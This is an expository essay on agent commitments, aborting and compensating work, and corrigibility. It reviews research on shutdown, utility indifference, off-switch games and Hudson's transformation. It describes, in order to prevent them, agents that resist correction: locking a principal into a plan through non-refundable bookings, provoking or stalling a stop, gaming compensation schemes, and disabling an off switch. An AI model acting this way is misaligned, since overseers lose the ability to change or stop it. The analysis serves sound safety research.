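Durfee and Satinder Singh (2015), in *Commitment Semantics for Sequential Decision Making Under Reward Uncertainty*, review the usual rules for breaking promises. Logical theories typically let an agent drop its part of a shared goal if it believes that its part is impossible, that the goal is no longer worth pursuing, or that others have dropped theirs. By convention, an agent that can't keep a commitment must tell those who depend on it. Durfee and Singh doubt that an agent should be free to abandon others merely because it has found something slightly better to do. Other researchers have attached a penalty to breaking a promise, but the recipient still can't tell how likely the agent is to break it anyway. For example, the Leeds venue may know its own cancellation fee but not that the organiser is already considering York.

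Durfee and Singh propose that an agent state a probability when it promises a result. The agent keeps its promise if it follows a policy that, when the promise was made, could be expected to bring about the result with at least that probability. In their example, a robot can open a gate for a person by flicking a switch that works 70% of the time. If it promises a 70% chance and tries once, it has kept its promise even if the gate stays shut. The robot is still bound by its promise if it later finds that a crowd near the switch makes the trip unpleasant. To be free to avoid crowds, it must allow for them when it makes the promise. With a perfectly reliable switch and a 50% chance of a crowd, it could promise a 50% chance of opening the gate and go only if the way is clear.

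This is a sensible standard for an agent whose own preferences change, but it causes trouble if the agent treats an instruction from its principal as a change of that kind. Good faith towards the Leeds venue would then require it to carry on in Leeds. The problem is less serious in Durfee and Singh's setting, where the agent makes its promise to its own user, who could presumably release it, though Durfee and Singh leave renegotiation aside. An agent that works for one person and makes promises to others should make promises that allow for that person changing their mind, for example by reserving the hall provisionally until Friday. The condition has to be narrow enough for the venue to plan around because, as Durfee and Singh note, a promise that holds only if nothing better turns up is worth nothing.

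### What to do about Leeds

Once the event moves to York, the agent can keep the promises that still fit, such as paying for the speakers' travel. It can renegotiate others, by asking the caterer to deliver to York or asking a speaker whether she is willing to make the longer journey. If she isn't, the agent has to make another arrangement with her or cancel. It will probably have to cancel the hall and pay the fee. It can also ask the organiser what she would prefer about any of these promises.

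The agent shouldn't ask its user about everything, but she may not know what it has promised on her behalf. When she changes the plan, a reasonable rule is for the agent to tell her which promises the change would break and then follow her decision. If she asks to move a conference out of Leeds, for example, the agent might tell her that cancelling the hall costs £300 and that the keynote speaker agreed to come because the venue was close to home. While it waits for her answer, it should make no more bookings in Leeds, but it shouldn't cancel the hall yet, because she may change her mind when she learns of the fee. The report must be accurate so that it informs her decision without steering it.

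The agent can only report what it knows. In Babli and colleagues' example, the first agent had announced where the van would be, but nobody told it that the second agent had planned around this. A speaker might have paid for a hotel beside the Leeds hall without telling the agent. The agent should also list everyone who has received the old plan, and the organiser should make sure they hear about the new one.

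### A harder case

Money can make up for a cancelled hall booking, but it wouldn't help in the situation that *Planning Challenges in Human-Robot Teaming* (Talamadupula, 2014) describes. A commander in a safe place directs a robot through a damaged, burning building to find and report injured people. She may change its goals during the mission, for instance by telling it to be at a rendezvous point at a certain time, and the robot has to adapt while respecting its commitments to the team. Finding the injured can conflict with getting out before the building collapses, and she can't always say in advance how to weigh one against the other.

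Suppose the robot has found a trapped man and promised to stay and light the way for the firefighters. The commander then orders it to the rendezvous point. The robot reports that the man is relying on it and that the firefighters may not find him in the dark. She repeats the order, and under the rule the robot leaves.

The case for leaving is that the commander may know something the robot doesn't. Another crew may be closer to the man, or the robot may be carrying a map that six other people need to get out. The robot can tell her about the man in a few seconds, but she may not have time to explain the whole rescue. If it stayed whenever it judged its promise more important, it would also stay when its judgement was wrong, and she couldn't rely on it when planning.

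But the commander may also be careless or even malicious. The man has no say in her decision, and the rule guarantees him only that she has heard about him. Without defying her, the robot can also tell him that it is leaving, send his position to the firefighters, and ask another robot to take over the promise. These steps may not be enough if leaving endangers him, though, and a robot that follows the rule will sometimes do harm that a disobedient robot would have avoided.

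Designers could let the robot refuse orders that would seriously harm a third party. This seems right if the commander tells it to report falsely that the wing is empty, because she can still move it or switch it off after it refuses. Refusing to leave the man is harder to justify, because she then loses the use of the robot when she needs it elsewhere. If designers allow that refusal, the robot should at least not interfere when she steers it out by remote control. Otherwise, a promise to anyone in the building could stop her from correcting it.

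The robot also had no authority to promise the man that it would stay, since the commander could call it away at any time. It should have said that it would stay unless she needed it elsewhere. He might then have kept shouting for help.

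## Stopping, pausing and undoing work in progress

When the robot has to leave the trapped man, stopping the task properly includes sending his position to the firefighters. The steps that tidy up when a task stops early are called an abort procedure. Many agent programs don't have one, so when somebody cancels a task, the program just stops working on it.

### Dropping, aborting and failing

*Aborting, suspending, and resuming goals and plans in BDI agents* (Harland, Morley and colleagues, 2015) distinguishes four operations. An agent that drops a task just stops working on it, while one that aborts a task also runs a clean-up afterwards. Suspending a task halts it, with a clean-up if necessary, so that the agent can resume it later, which may take some preparation. Dropping is fine for a task that has succeeded or no longer matters, and Harland and colleagues also allow it in emergencies.

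They designed these operations for belief-desire-intention (BDI) agents, which record their beliefs about the world and pursue each goal with plans from a library. In their main example, Alice, an office worker, wants to submit a paper to a conference. Her software assistant has obtained a paper number from a company registry and asked her manager for clearance to publish. Then Alice learns that she can't attend. If the assistant just dropped the task, the manager would keep considering an unneeded request, and the registry would hold a number for a paper that would never exist.

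Aborting a task also differs from failing at it. *Aborting Tasks in BDI Agents* (Thangarajah, Harland and colleagues, 2007) explains that a failure leaves the need in place, so the agent may reasonably try again, whereas aborting removes the need. If an agent treated the organiser's "call it off" as the failure of its Leeds plan, or aborted only the plan and kept the goal, it might book a hall in Harrogate instead.

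### The order in which things stop

Harland and colleagues attach an optional clean-up, which they call an abort-method, to each plan. Suppose the organiser calls off the workshop after the agent has reserved the hall and confirmed the speakers, while it is booking trains and arranging the catering. The agent would then:

1. Abort the two subtasks in progress. It lets any action already under way finish, then returns the tickets it has bought and withdraws the catering order.
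2. Wait until both of these clean-ups have ended.
3. Run the clean-up for the workshop plan itself, which cancels the hall and tells the speakers.
4. Drop the goal without trying any other plan.

The command travels down from the workshop to its subtasks, but the clean-ups run from the bottom up. This lets the agent tell each speaker that it has already returned her ticket, but the speakers hear nothing until the train company has dealt with the refunds. If a speaker is about to leave for the station, she needs the message first, so the designer would have to move it to an earlier clean-up.

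Suspension runs in the other direction, from the top down. The agent first marks the task and everything under it as inactive, so that no new step starts while it works out what to do. It then suspends the top plan before the subtasks, because the top plan's suspend-method might abort them outright. When Alice puts her paper on hold, for example, the assistant withdraws the clearance request because her company allows clearances only for active work.

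Pausing everything before deliberating seems right for almost any interruption by a principal, because it does little harm and stops the agent from buying more tickets while it considers what to do about the ones it has. The exception is a single long action, such as the comet lander's drilling, because Harland and colleagues also treat actions as indivisible.

### Picking a task up again

If the organiser writes "do nothing more until Monday", the agent should be ready to continue on Monday but shouldn't assume that nothing has changed. In *Suspending and Resuming Tasks in BDI Agents*, Thangarajah, Harland and colleagues (2008) attach a reconsideration condition to each suspended task. When the condition becomes true, the agent resumes by default, but it can also keep waiting or abort the task. In their example, Alice's assistant puts a laptop purchase on hold because she is short of money,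 and she may no longer want the laptop by the time the money arrives.

The principal who orders a pause should set the condition for ending it. If the organiser says "wait until I've spoken to the dean", an agent that chose its own condition might pick one that is met in five minutes, before she has had that conversation.

When the agent resumes a plan, it checks the plan's in-conditions. These are facts that must stay true for as long as the plan runs, unlike preconditions, which matter only when the agent selects the plan. If the venue released its provisional hold on the hall over the weekend, an in-condition of having a hall is now false. By default the agent then aborts that plan and looks for another. If the plan has its own resume-method, the agent runs that first and relies on it to check the in-conditions.

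Some finished work may need repeating. Alice's assistant has to send the clearance request again because it withdrew the first one. The check also covers only what the designer thought to write down. If a speaker accepted other work on Saturday, the agent won't notice unless the speaker's availability is one of the in-conditions.

### When the clean-up fails

Harland and colleagues assume that every clean-up ends without failing or being aborted or suspended. Otherwise, each clean-up might need its own clean-up, without end. They acknowledge that real clean-ups can fail. When one does, their agent stops executing it without further deliberation, although some agent platforms let the designer specify a different response.

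Suppose the agent emails the Leeds venue to cancel and the message bounces. If the agent gives up without telling the organiser, she will think she has cancelled a hall that the venue is still going to charge her for. Giving up is defensible, since the agent shouldn't keep trying forever, but it should at least tell her that the booking still stands so that she can ring the venue herself.

The evidence for the whole mechanism is a formal specification and a prototype that ran Alice's example. These show that an agent can carry out these operations in a definite order, but Harland and colleagues leave proofs of the mechanism's properties to later work.

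### Why compensation is not reversal

Database researchers had already faced the problem of stopping long jobs partway. A database transaction is a group of operations, such as taking money from one account and adding it to another, that either all take effect or none do. If something goes wrong halfway, the database returns to the state it saved at the start. To make this possible, it usually keeps other users away from the records involved until the transaction ends. This works for a transfer that takes a second, but a job lasting several days would keep anyone else who needed those records waiting until it finished.

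Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987), in *SAGAS*, proposed splitting such a job into a sequence of shorter transactions, with other people's work allowed in between. They called the sequence a saga. Either all its transactions succeed, or the system runs compensating transactions to amend what it has done so far. If the steps are T₁, T₂ and so on, with compensations C₁, C₂ and so on, a saga that stops after step j typically runs as

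T₁, T₂, …, Tⱼ, Cⱼ, …, C₂, C₁.

The compensations run in reverse order because later steps may depend on earlier ones. The agent would first return the speakers' train tickets, then tell them that the event was off, and finally cancel the hall.

Reversing an action usually doesn't leave things as they were before it. In *Recovery within Long Running Transactions*, Colombo and Pace distinguish a rollback, which leaves no evidence of the action or its reversal, from a compensation, which is a further action that counteracts the first as far as possible. A bank that reverses a transfer may charge a fee, and even if it doesn't, the account now shows two transfers instead of none. They also describe a bookshop that can roll back an order as long as everything happens on its own computers. Once it has placed an order with a shipping agent, it can only compensate, perhaps by paying to have the books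 sent back.

Most of the workshop plan is on the far side of that line:

| Finished step | Compensation | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Reserve the hall | Cancel the booking | The organiser loses her deposit |
| Confirm the speakers | Tell them the event is off | A speaker may have turned down other work |
| Book the trains | Return the tickets | The train company may keep a fee |
| Print the badges | None | A box of useless badges |
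| Send the invitations | Send a second message | Some guests may read only the first |

If the organiser loses a £200 deposit when the agent cancels the hall, she is worse off than if she had never started, so the agent shouldn't tell her that it has "undone" the booking. It should tell her that it has cancelled the hall and that she has lost the deposit.

Compensations also vary in how specific they are to the job. Korth, Levy and Silberschatz describe a range from the traditional undo to special-purpose actions that depend on the application. Deleting an unsent draft of the programme is close to a traditional undo, but someone has to think about what an apology to a keynote speaker should say.

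A change of plan is harder to handle than a cancellation, because only some of the finished steps need compensating. If the organiser moves the workshop to York, the agent should cancel the hall but keep the speakers. A system that could only undo the whole sequence in reverse would dismiss the speakers and then invite them again. *Compensation is Not Enough* (Greenfield, Fekete and colleagues, 2003) studied how businesses cancel long-running dealings with one another, including when a user changes their mind. Its case study of electronic purchasing found that the standard combination of fault-handling and compensation did not meet the requirements. A fixed compensation for each step might be too simple for the workshop, for example, because the cost of cancelling can depend on timing. If the venue refunds deposits only until Friday, the agent needs to know the date before it can tell the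 organiser what cancelling will cost.

### Taking the soda off the plate

An agent can also work out for itself what to undo. Thierauf, Thielstrom and colleagues (2022), in *Do this instead*, built software for robots whose instructors correct themselves aloud. The software looks for words such as "actually", "no" or "sorry" at the start or end of an instruction, and checks that the instruction resembles the previous one. If the robot has already started work, it then:

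1. halts the current action;
2. works out the new goal, filling any gaps from the earlier instruction;
3. compares the current state with the new goal and picks out the facts that conflict with it;
4. plans and carries out an "undo" goal in which those facts are no longer true;
5. plans for the new goal from there.

The software was demonstrated in five scenarios. In three, the robot had not yet changed anything around it. For example, a mobile robot on its way to one desk turned towards another. The other two used a robotic arm that packed meals. In one, an operator asked for meal two (peanut butter, orange juice and grapes), then asked for fries instead of grapes while the arm was handling the peanut butter. Nothing done so far conflicted with the new order, so only the rest of the plan changed. In the last scenario, the arm had put a soda on the plate for meal three when the operator switched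 to meal one (peaches, cereal and milk). The software detected that on(plate, soda) conflicted with the new meal and set the goal not(on(plate, soda)), so the arm took the soda off and then packed meal one.

Thierauf and colleagues also tested whether people would interpret corrections as the software did. They showed 30 people pictures with written instructions and asked them to click on the right object or place. Of 1,080 choices, 997 (about 92%) matched the software's. Agreement was 97% when a correction named a new place, as in "Go to the lake" followed by "Actually, go to the city". It was lowest, at 79%, for relative movements, as in "Move down" followed by "Move up instead". These questions were the closest to undoing work, because the software treats the first movement as already made and needing to be undone. Participants only clicked on pictures, so none of them had to put a real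 object back.

The method assumes that the robot can undo what it has done. Thierauf and colleagues point out that this fails when the robot has broken something or told someone something, though they expect it to hold for much of the moving, assembling and placing that robots do. Applying the method to the workshop raises two more problems. First, the method undoes old work before planning new work, so the agent would cancel the Leeds hall before finding out whether York had one. That order is harmless with a soda, but if York is full, the organiser ends up with no hall. Second, the method looks for conflicts in the current state regardless of who caused them. If a colleague of the organiser had separately booked a room in Leeds for a dinner, the agent might cancel that too. To avoid this, the agent needs a record of which bookings it made.

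### Told to stop with the paint open

In an example from the literature on corrigibility, an agent is painting its principal's car when he tells it to shut down. If it obeys at once, it might spill the paint and leave a mess that is hard to remove. It begins to put the brushes away and asks whether it should stop immediately or put the paint away first. He says it can clean up, so it does and then shuts down.

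Tidying up before stopping works well when the principal is patient and standing nearby. But he might have given the order because fumes were getting into the house, or because the agent was behaving strangely. Stopping immediately is then better, even if it ruins a brush. It also doesn't rely on the agent's judgement. If the agent is faulty, its belief that there is time to tidy up may be part of the fault.

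Asking whether to clean up first leaves the decision to the person who knows why he gave the order, provided he is free to answer. If he is dealing with paint fumes, he shouldn't have to discuss brushes. An agent could also use questions to gain time, by asking one after another or by wording them so that only one answer sounds sensible ("Shall I put the paint away, or ruin your drive?"). It would be safer to allow the agent one plainly worded question and have it treat a few seconds of silence as an instruction to stop. The agent should also keep still while it waits, if that is safe, so that it doesn't finish the clean-up before he can refuse it.

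The designers can instead allow a short clean-up in advance. Let m be the cost of the mess it prevents, t the time it takes, p the chance that a stop command is urgent, and h the harm that each second of delay does when it is. The clean-up is worth allowing if

m > p × h × t.

Suppose stopping immediately would leave a mess that costs £100, one stop in 50 is urgent, and each second of delay in an urgent stop does £50 of harm. Letting the agent clean up for one minute before it stops has an expected cost of 0.02 × £50 × 60 = £60, so it is worth allowing. A two-minute clean-up has an expected cost of £120, so it isn't. These numbers are invented, and in practice the harm per second of delay would be very hard to estimate for an agent that could do serious damage.

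The formula averages over all stop commands, but the principal often knows whether a particular command is urgent. Like the comet lander's operators, the principal therefore needs two commands: "stop", which permits the short clean-up, and "stop now", which doesn't. If there is room for only one button, it should mean "stop now", because a frightened person will press whatever button is there.

### How tidying up becomes carrying on

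Without a limit on cleanup, an agent told to stop painting a car might close the tin and then notice that the wet edge on the door will dry into a visible line. It might finish the door, find that it no longer matches the wing, and paint the wing as well. An hour later, it would shut down with the whole car painted. The agent could do this without meaning to disobey if it counted an unfinished job as a mess to clean up.

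Stopping can also cost more money than finishing. Suppose cancelling every booking for the workshop would lose £900, while going ahead would cost another £600. An agent told to cancel the workshop as cheaply as possible might conclude that it should go ahead.

The BDI designs allow this. An abort-method can be any program and can adopt new goals. A suspend-method may even run the plan to completion, which Thangarajah and colleagues suggested in 2008 for plans that are quick and use no resources. This is reasonable if a programmer wrote the method and knows what it will do, but less so if the agent works out its own clean-up. A later design, which Thangarajah, Harland and colleagues describe in *Operational Behaviour for Executing, Suspending, and Aborting Goals in BDI Agent Systems*, also makes the clean-up harder to interrupt. While the agent is aborting a goal, top-level commands no longer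 apply to that goal. If the clean-up turned into another hour of painting, a second order to stop would have no effect.

A time limit prevents the longest delays, but it has to cover the whole stop. If each plan may spend c(P) on its own clean-up, and subtasks clean up in parallel, the total for a plan P is

C(P) = c(P) + the largest C(Q) among its active subtasks Q.

If each plan has up to one minute to stop, a chain of five nested plans could take five minutes. The timer should run outside the agent, for example in a switch that cuts the power after 60 seconds, so that the agent can't extend its own deadline.

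A minute is still long enough to do harm, so the designers should also list the actions a clean-up may include. The painter could put down the brush, close the tin and switch off the sprayer, but not put any more paint on the car. A useful general rule is to forbid anything that brings the abandoned goal closer. The designers should also list exceptions to this rule. For example, a robot fitting a wheel should tighten the nuts before it leaves the car.

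A "stop now" command must also work during the clean-up, and the agent must not respond by starting another clean-up. This requires giving up the uninterruptible state in the BDI design. The clean-up may then be left half finished, so the agent should keep a running record of what it has completed.

These limits need adjusting for the workshop, where a venue may take two days to answer an email. A 60-second timer would stop the agent from recovering any deposits. It would be better for the agent to halt all bookings immediately and give the organiser a list of what is outstanding. It could then pursue the refunds she approves, but could not spend more than a set amount or book anything new. If she says "stop now" during those two days, the agent stops writing to the venue and she has to chase the deposit herself.

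## Why an agent might resist a change, and goals designed to remove the reason

An agent can work against the organiser before she has sent any message. Suppose its designers built it to finish the plan it starts with, so it scores 10 if the workshop goes ahead in Leeds as planned and 0 if she changes the plan. It can book either of two equally good halls. If it books the refundable one, there is a 30% chance that she will change the plan later. Booking the non-refundable one takes 1 point off the agent's score but lowers that chance to 10%, because she would lose money by moving the workshop. The agent's expected score is 8 with the non-refundable hall and 7 with the refundable one, so it chooses the booking that discourages her from changing the plan.

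The agent expects 0.7 × 10 = 7 from the refundable hall and 0.9 × 10 − 1 = 8 from the other one. It pays extra for a worse contract because that contract makes the organiser less likely to change her mind. It hasn't disobeyed her, since nobody told it which kind of booking to make. If she still writes "make it York", it may comply at once.

In general, let V be the agent's score for finishing the original plan, p₀ and p₁ the chances of a change without and with the lock-in, and c the cost of the lock-in. Locking her in pays whenever

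V(p₀ − p₁) > c.

Here the left side is 2 and the right side is 1. The left side can be large only if p₀ is large, so the agent gains most by preventing the organiser from changing the plan when she is most likely to want to change it.

If the designers penalized the agent for booking non-refundable halls, it could still announce Leeds early or schedule her review for the day after the deposit is due. Soares and colleagues argue that such penalties leave the incentive in place, so the agent looks for ways to influence people that fall outside the designers' definition of manipulation. Hudson (2026), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, adds that designers cannot list every way of blocking a change, and that the agent may notice some they missed. It would be better to give the agent a goal that doesn't reward blocking changes.

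### Compensating the agent for a change

The agent locks the organiser in because it loses 10 points if she changes the plan. The designers could give it x points whenever she makes a change. The refundable hall would then be worth 7 + 0.3x points to the agent and the non-refundable one 8 + 0.1x, so locking her in would be better for the agent only if x is below 5.

If x is too large, the agent has a reason to provoke a change instead. Suppose it could spend 1 to raise the chance of a change from 30% to 50%, perhaps by choosing a hall with broken heating. That option is worth 4 + 0.5x, which beats the refundable hall if x is above 15. Soares and colleagues prove general versions of both results for a shutdown button, and warn that an agent with too high a reward for being shut down might deliberately do harm to get somebody to press the button.

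Any x between 5 and 15 works in this example, but only because interfering lowers the agent's score by 1. If interfering lowered it by almost nothing, x would have to be almost exactly 10, the score the agent would have had without a change.

Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, had already proposed a way to calculate the right amount. Armstrong imagined an AI system wired to explosives, with a person ready to detonate them if it turned against humanity. The system would have a reason to seize the detonator or control the person. If it valued being blown up exactly as much as not being blown up, it wouldn't bother. For each possible world ω in which the event happens, Armstrong replaces the agent's utility u(ω) with

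v(ω) = u(ω) − U(E₁) + U(E₀).

E₁ is the set of worlds with the same history up to that point in which the event happens, E₀ is the set with the same history in which it doesn't, and U is the agent's expected utility in each set. Worlds without the event keep their old utility. In the workshop example, a change is now worth 10 after the agent books the refundable hall and 9 after it books the other. The agent therefore expects 10 from the first and 9 from the second, however likely a change is, so it chooses the refundable hall.

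The correction can go wrong if the agent has some control over when the change happens. Soares and colleagues described an agent that bets on a coin after building a small arm to press its own shutdown button if it loses. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) simulates this with an agent that makes cars. If the agent wins, it makes 20 cars, twice the normal number. If it loses, it makes none and the arm presses the button. Some versions of the correction base the compensation on the bet's expected value just before the result. With an even chance of winning, that value is 10 cars, so the agent gets 20 for a win and a credit of 10 for a loss. Betting therefore averages 15, compared with 10 for not betting.

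The workshop agent could use the same trick by booking a garden that is excellent in sunshine but useless in rain, and setting up an email that would persuade the organiser to cancel if it rained. Armstrong recommended tying the correction to an event with a constant probability, such as a quantum measurement. The agent can influence an organiser's decisions, so their probability isn't constant.

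The result also depends on when the designers calculate the compensation. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) considers a version that, on shutdown, gives the agent the reward it would have expected once it had reached a state with a button. The agent is then indifferent to the button, but it may still avoid such states or turn itself into an agent that has no button. In the workshop, it would be indifferent to what the organiser decided at a review meeting, but it might arrange the work so that the meeting never took place. One possible repair is to give the agent the reward it would have expected if it had avoided shutdown altogether.

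Even when the correction works, it removes only the agent's reasons to interfere. Carey and Everitt point out that an indifferent agent need not make sure it receives the right instructions, keep itself ready for changes, or avoid creating other agents that resist shutdown. Armstrong also worried that an agent that rewrites itself might keep the correction but place more value on turning against people in situations the correction doesn't cover.

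### Learning as if nobody had interrupted

An agent can also learn to lock people into a plan by trial and error, without any model of the organiser. If it has run hundreds of workshops, it may find that those with refundable halls scored lower on average.

Orseau and Armstrong studied this problem in 2016. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) describes their set-up, in which an interruption replaces the agent's chosen action with one from a separate "interruption policy". An agent is safely interruptible if it still learns behaviour that would be optimal without further interruptions.

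Some standard learning methods, such as Q-learning, already remove the reason to resist. Q-learning values a situation by the best action available there, whatever the agent did next, while Sarsa values it by the action the agent took. Suppose the organiser makes the agent switch to York, which scores 0, after 30% of refundable bookings and 10% of non-refundable ones. Sarsa averages those cases with the rest and learns values of 7 for refundable bookings and 8 for non-refundable ones, so the agent comes to avoid refundable halls. Q-learning also learns that switching to York scores 0, but it values each booking by the best next step, which is to carry on with Leeds. It learns values of 10 and 9, so the agent still prefers refundable halls.

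*AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) groups Sarsa with policy-gradient methods, which developers commonly use to train language models. It adds that a simple modification can sometimes make such methods safely interruptible.

But Q-learning loses its advantage if the change reaches the agent as an event in the world. Suppose the organiser sends a message that makes Leeds worthless after 30% of refundable bookings. Q-learning averages over what can happen after an action, so it also gives 7 and 8. Hudson notes that the approach requires a description of the world that leaves out both the agent and the shutdown signals. An agent that takes its instructions by email, and plans around what those emails might contain, doesn't meet that requirement.

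### An agent that is unsure what the organiser wants

The agents described so far have a fixed idea of success. The robot in *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) tries to do what a human wants but isn't certain what that is. It can act at once, switch itself off, or announce its planned action and wait for the human to either let it go ahead or switch the robot off.

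Suppose the agent is about to buy the speakers' train tickets to Leeds. It thinks there is a 70% chance that the purchase is worth 10 to the organiser, and a 30% chance that it is worth −10 because she is about to choose York. Buying at once has an expected value of 7 − 3 = 4, and switching off is worth 0. If the agent asks first, and she always answers in her own interest, it buys the tickets only when they are useful. Asking is therefore worth 7, so her veto is worth 3 to the agent. The agent has no reason to stop her changing the plan, because it learns from the change that York is better for her.

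In general, let U be the unknown value of the action and π(U) the chance that the human allows it. The advantage of asking is

Δ = E[π(U)U] − max{E[U], 0}.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the human chooses rationally, the robot's incentive to let her decide whether it acts (Δ) is never negative, and is positive whenever the robot thinks the action could turn out either good or bad for her.

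The proof assumes that the human knows what is good for her. If the organiser gives the wrong answer with probability e, asking is worth 7 − 10e, so once e is above 0.3, the agent does better by buying the tickets without asking. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that takes a toddler to preschool and shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch. That is sensible, but in this design the robot judges who is too irrational to hold the switch. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) also starts from the point that the robot can't always trust the human to be rational. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that if the human has limited rationality, the robot leaves its switch alone only if the robot is uncertain, though uncertainty may not be enough.

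The robot's reason to ask also fades as it learns. If its belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², then

Δ = σ²E[π′(U)] − |μ|Pr(C),

where π′ is the rate at which the human becomes more likely to allow an action as its value rises, and C is the event that she overrules the robot's best guess. The first term shrinks with σ². After many workshops for the same organiser, the agent might be 99% sure that she wants the tickets. Buying them at once is then worth 9.8 and asking is worth 9.9 − 10e, so it stops asking if it thinks she makes mistakes more than 1% of the time. An agent that has served her well for years would be the least willing to let her stop it.

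Hadfield-Menell and colleagues analysed a single decision and left longer sequences to later work. They point out that a robot with another source of information about what the human wants might disable its off switch, consult that source, and then decide for itself. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* also leaves repeated play as an open question.

Asking also takes up the organiser's time. If answering each question lowers her payoff by more than 3, the agent in the first example should buy the tickets without consulting her. That is the right decision by her own standards, but in a plan with hundreds of small purchases, she could end up able to veto very few of them.

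Designers can't solve these problems just by making the agent less certain about what the human wants, because an agent with no idea can't choose a useful action to propose. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues calculate that a robot produces the most value when its uncertainty matches the evidence it has, and that the loss from extra uncertainty grows with the number of actions it can choose from.

Uncertainty also doesn't help if the designers made a mistake about what the agent should be uncertain about. Soares and colleagues imagine an agent whose programmers told it to maximise people's internal satisfaction and expected to correct it by saying when they were dissatisfied. The agent might investigate whether opiates or stimulants satisfy people more, and still resist anyone who tried to stop it from drugging people.

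### Making the agent neutral about how long it runs

Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, asks which features of an agent's preferences lead it to interfere with a shutdown button. The agent can leave the button alone, try to prevent someone from pressing it, or try to cause a press. Thornley's First Theorem covers agents that meet six conditions:

- Their preference between two options doesn't depend on what else is on offer.
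- They predict their own next choice and take it into account.
- They don't care, for its own sake, whether they have tried to manipulate the button.
- They don't mind how probability is divided between outcomes to which they are indifferent.
- Their preferences are transitive, so if they like A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, they like A at least as much as C.
- They prefer a better chance of a better outcome.

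Such an agent reliably tries to prevent the button press if it would rather keep running, and tries to cause it if it would rather shut down.

An agent could avoid this result by having no preference either way, but Thornley's Second Theorem makes that unlikely for a useful agent. The theorem also assumes completeness, which means that for any two options the agent either prefers one or is exactly indifferent. Suppose an agent discovers facts, and prefers more facts to fewer in runs of the same length. A short run and a long run can each yield between zero and five facts, making 36 possible short-long pairs. The agent can be indifferent in at most six of these pairs, so it prefers either the short run or the long one in at least 30.

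The Third Theorem covers cases where interfering with the button lowers the agent's score, as with the non-refundable hall. An agent is patient if it sometimes gives up a small gain now for a larger one later. According to the theorem, even a slightly patient agent will sometimes accept a lower score early on to influence the button later, and the more patient it is, the more it will give up. This is a problem because a planner needs patience to organise a workshop.

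Thornley suggests giving agents incomplete preferences. Someone who can't say whether she would rather be a lawyer or a musician may still be unable to say after the law firm offers her another £100 a year. If she had been exactly indifferent, the extra £100 would have made her prefer law. Thornley would train agents to have this kind of gap in their preferences between any two histories of different lengths, and to have preferences only between histories of the same length. Such an agent chooses as if it could not affect how long it runs.

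This would remove the lock-in if the organiser's change were an order to stop. If the agent's run goes to the end, the refundable hall scores 10 and the other 9. If she cuts the run short, they score 0 and −1. The refundable hall is better in both cases, and the agent ignores that the other hall makes a full-length run more likely. But "make it York" doesn't shorten the run, because the agent goes on to organise the workshop in York. The agent can still prefer a run in which she never asks for the change, so it still has a reason for the lock-in.

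Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, describes how Cullen and colleagues trained agents of this kind to collect coins on a small grid. They rewarded neutrality about length, which they measured as

−Σ Pr(L = l) log₂ Pr(L = l),

where L is the length of the run. This is highest when every possible length is equally likely. They also rewarded the agents for collecting as many coins as possible for whatever length they ended up with. The agents came close to the best possible results on both measures.

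Thorstad objects that neutrality can lead an agent to forgo large rewards. Suppose a game lasts two steps, but pressing a button adds three more. A neutral agent presses the button half the time, even if the longer game offers a thousand extra coins. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure of usefulness differs from the ordinary one for this reason. Hudson worries that such an agent treats a tiny chance of surviving a shutdown command as a certainty, so it might keep preparing for work that it will almost certainly never do.

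Thorstad also doubts that the First Theorem shows dangerous agents would be hard to shut down. A dog may prefer to eat whatever it finds in the street and still drop it when its owner says so. Similarly, an agent might prefer to keep running until someone asks it to stop, and then prefer to stop. The request could be evidence that carrying on would do harm, or the agent might care about respecting people's wishes. This reply is reasonable if a human has already given a warning, but it doesn't cover the workshop agent, which books the non-refundable hall before the organiser has asked for anything.

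The designers could also train the agent to dislike manipulating people's choices. Thornley considers this for the shutdown button, but argues that nobody could be confident that the training had produced a dislike strong and general enough for every likely situation.

### Hudson's corrigibility transformation

Hudson's method starts with almost any goal and changes what the agent gets credit for. In this framework, a goal consists of a reward function and a discount factor γ, which sets how much later rewards count compared with immediate ones. An update is a change to that goal. The transformation has four steps:

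1. Let the agent reject updates at no cost. Every action a now comes in two versions: a₀, which rejects any update that arrives, and a₁, which accepts it.
2. For each action, predict Q(s, a₀), the total reward under the original goal if the agent takes that action in state s and rejects updates.
3. Give both versions of the action that score, and add a small bonus δ to the version that accepts updates.
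4. Set γ to zero, so that the agent maximises only the score of its current action. Pay the score after the agent chooses the action but before it carries it out.

The new reward is therefore

R_C(s, a₀) = Q(s, a₀) and R_C(s, a₁) = Q(s, a₀) + δ.

With a bonus of 0.5, the choice of hall looks like this:

| Choice | Original score | Transformed score |
|---|---|---|
| Refundable hall, accept changes | 7 | 10.5 |
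| Refundable hall, reject changes | 10 | 10 |
| Non-refundable hall, accept changes | 8 | 9.5 |
| Non-refundable hall, reject changes | 9 | 9 |

An agent with the original goal that cannot reject changes picks the non-refundable hall, for a score of 8. If it can reject changes without penalty, it has no reason to guard against them, so it picks the refundable hall, which scores 10 against 9. But it would then refuse to move to York. The transformed scores keep the 10 and the 9 for the two halls and make accepting a change slightly better than rejecting it. The agent therefore books the refundable hall and goes to York when asked.

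The agent can plan ahead while maximising one step at a time, because the predictions in step 2 cover the rest of the plan. For example, it reserves a hall before ordering the catering, since the reverse order would lower the predicted total. Setting γ to zero removes the agent's interest in its own future scores, which would otherwise give it a reason to avoid updates.

### What the theorem requires

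Hudson calls a goal corrigible if the agent's best actions would stay the same even if the goal were certain to survive every update sent through designated channels. The main theorem says that the transformed goal has this property, and that until the first update signal arrives it performs as well as the original. It depends on several conditions:

- The original goal must not place any value on the agent's keeping that goal.
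- For the claim about performance, an action must have the same results whichever goal the agent has. This could fail if caterers offered better terms to an agent that they knew would accept changes, though Hudson expects such differences to favour the transformed agent.
- Interfering with updates must cost something. If the two halls had the same price, both would score 10, and the agent might choose either.

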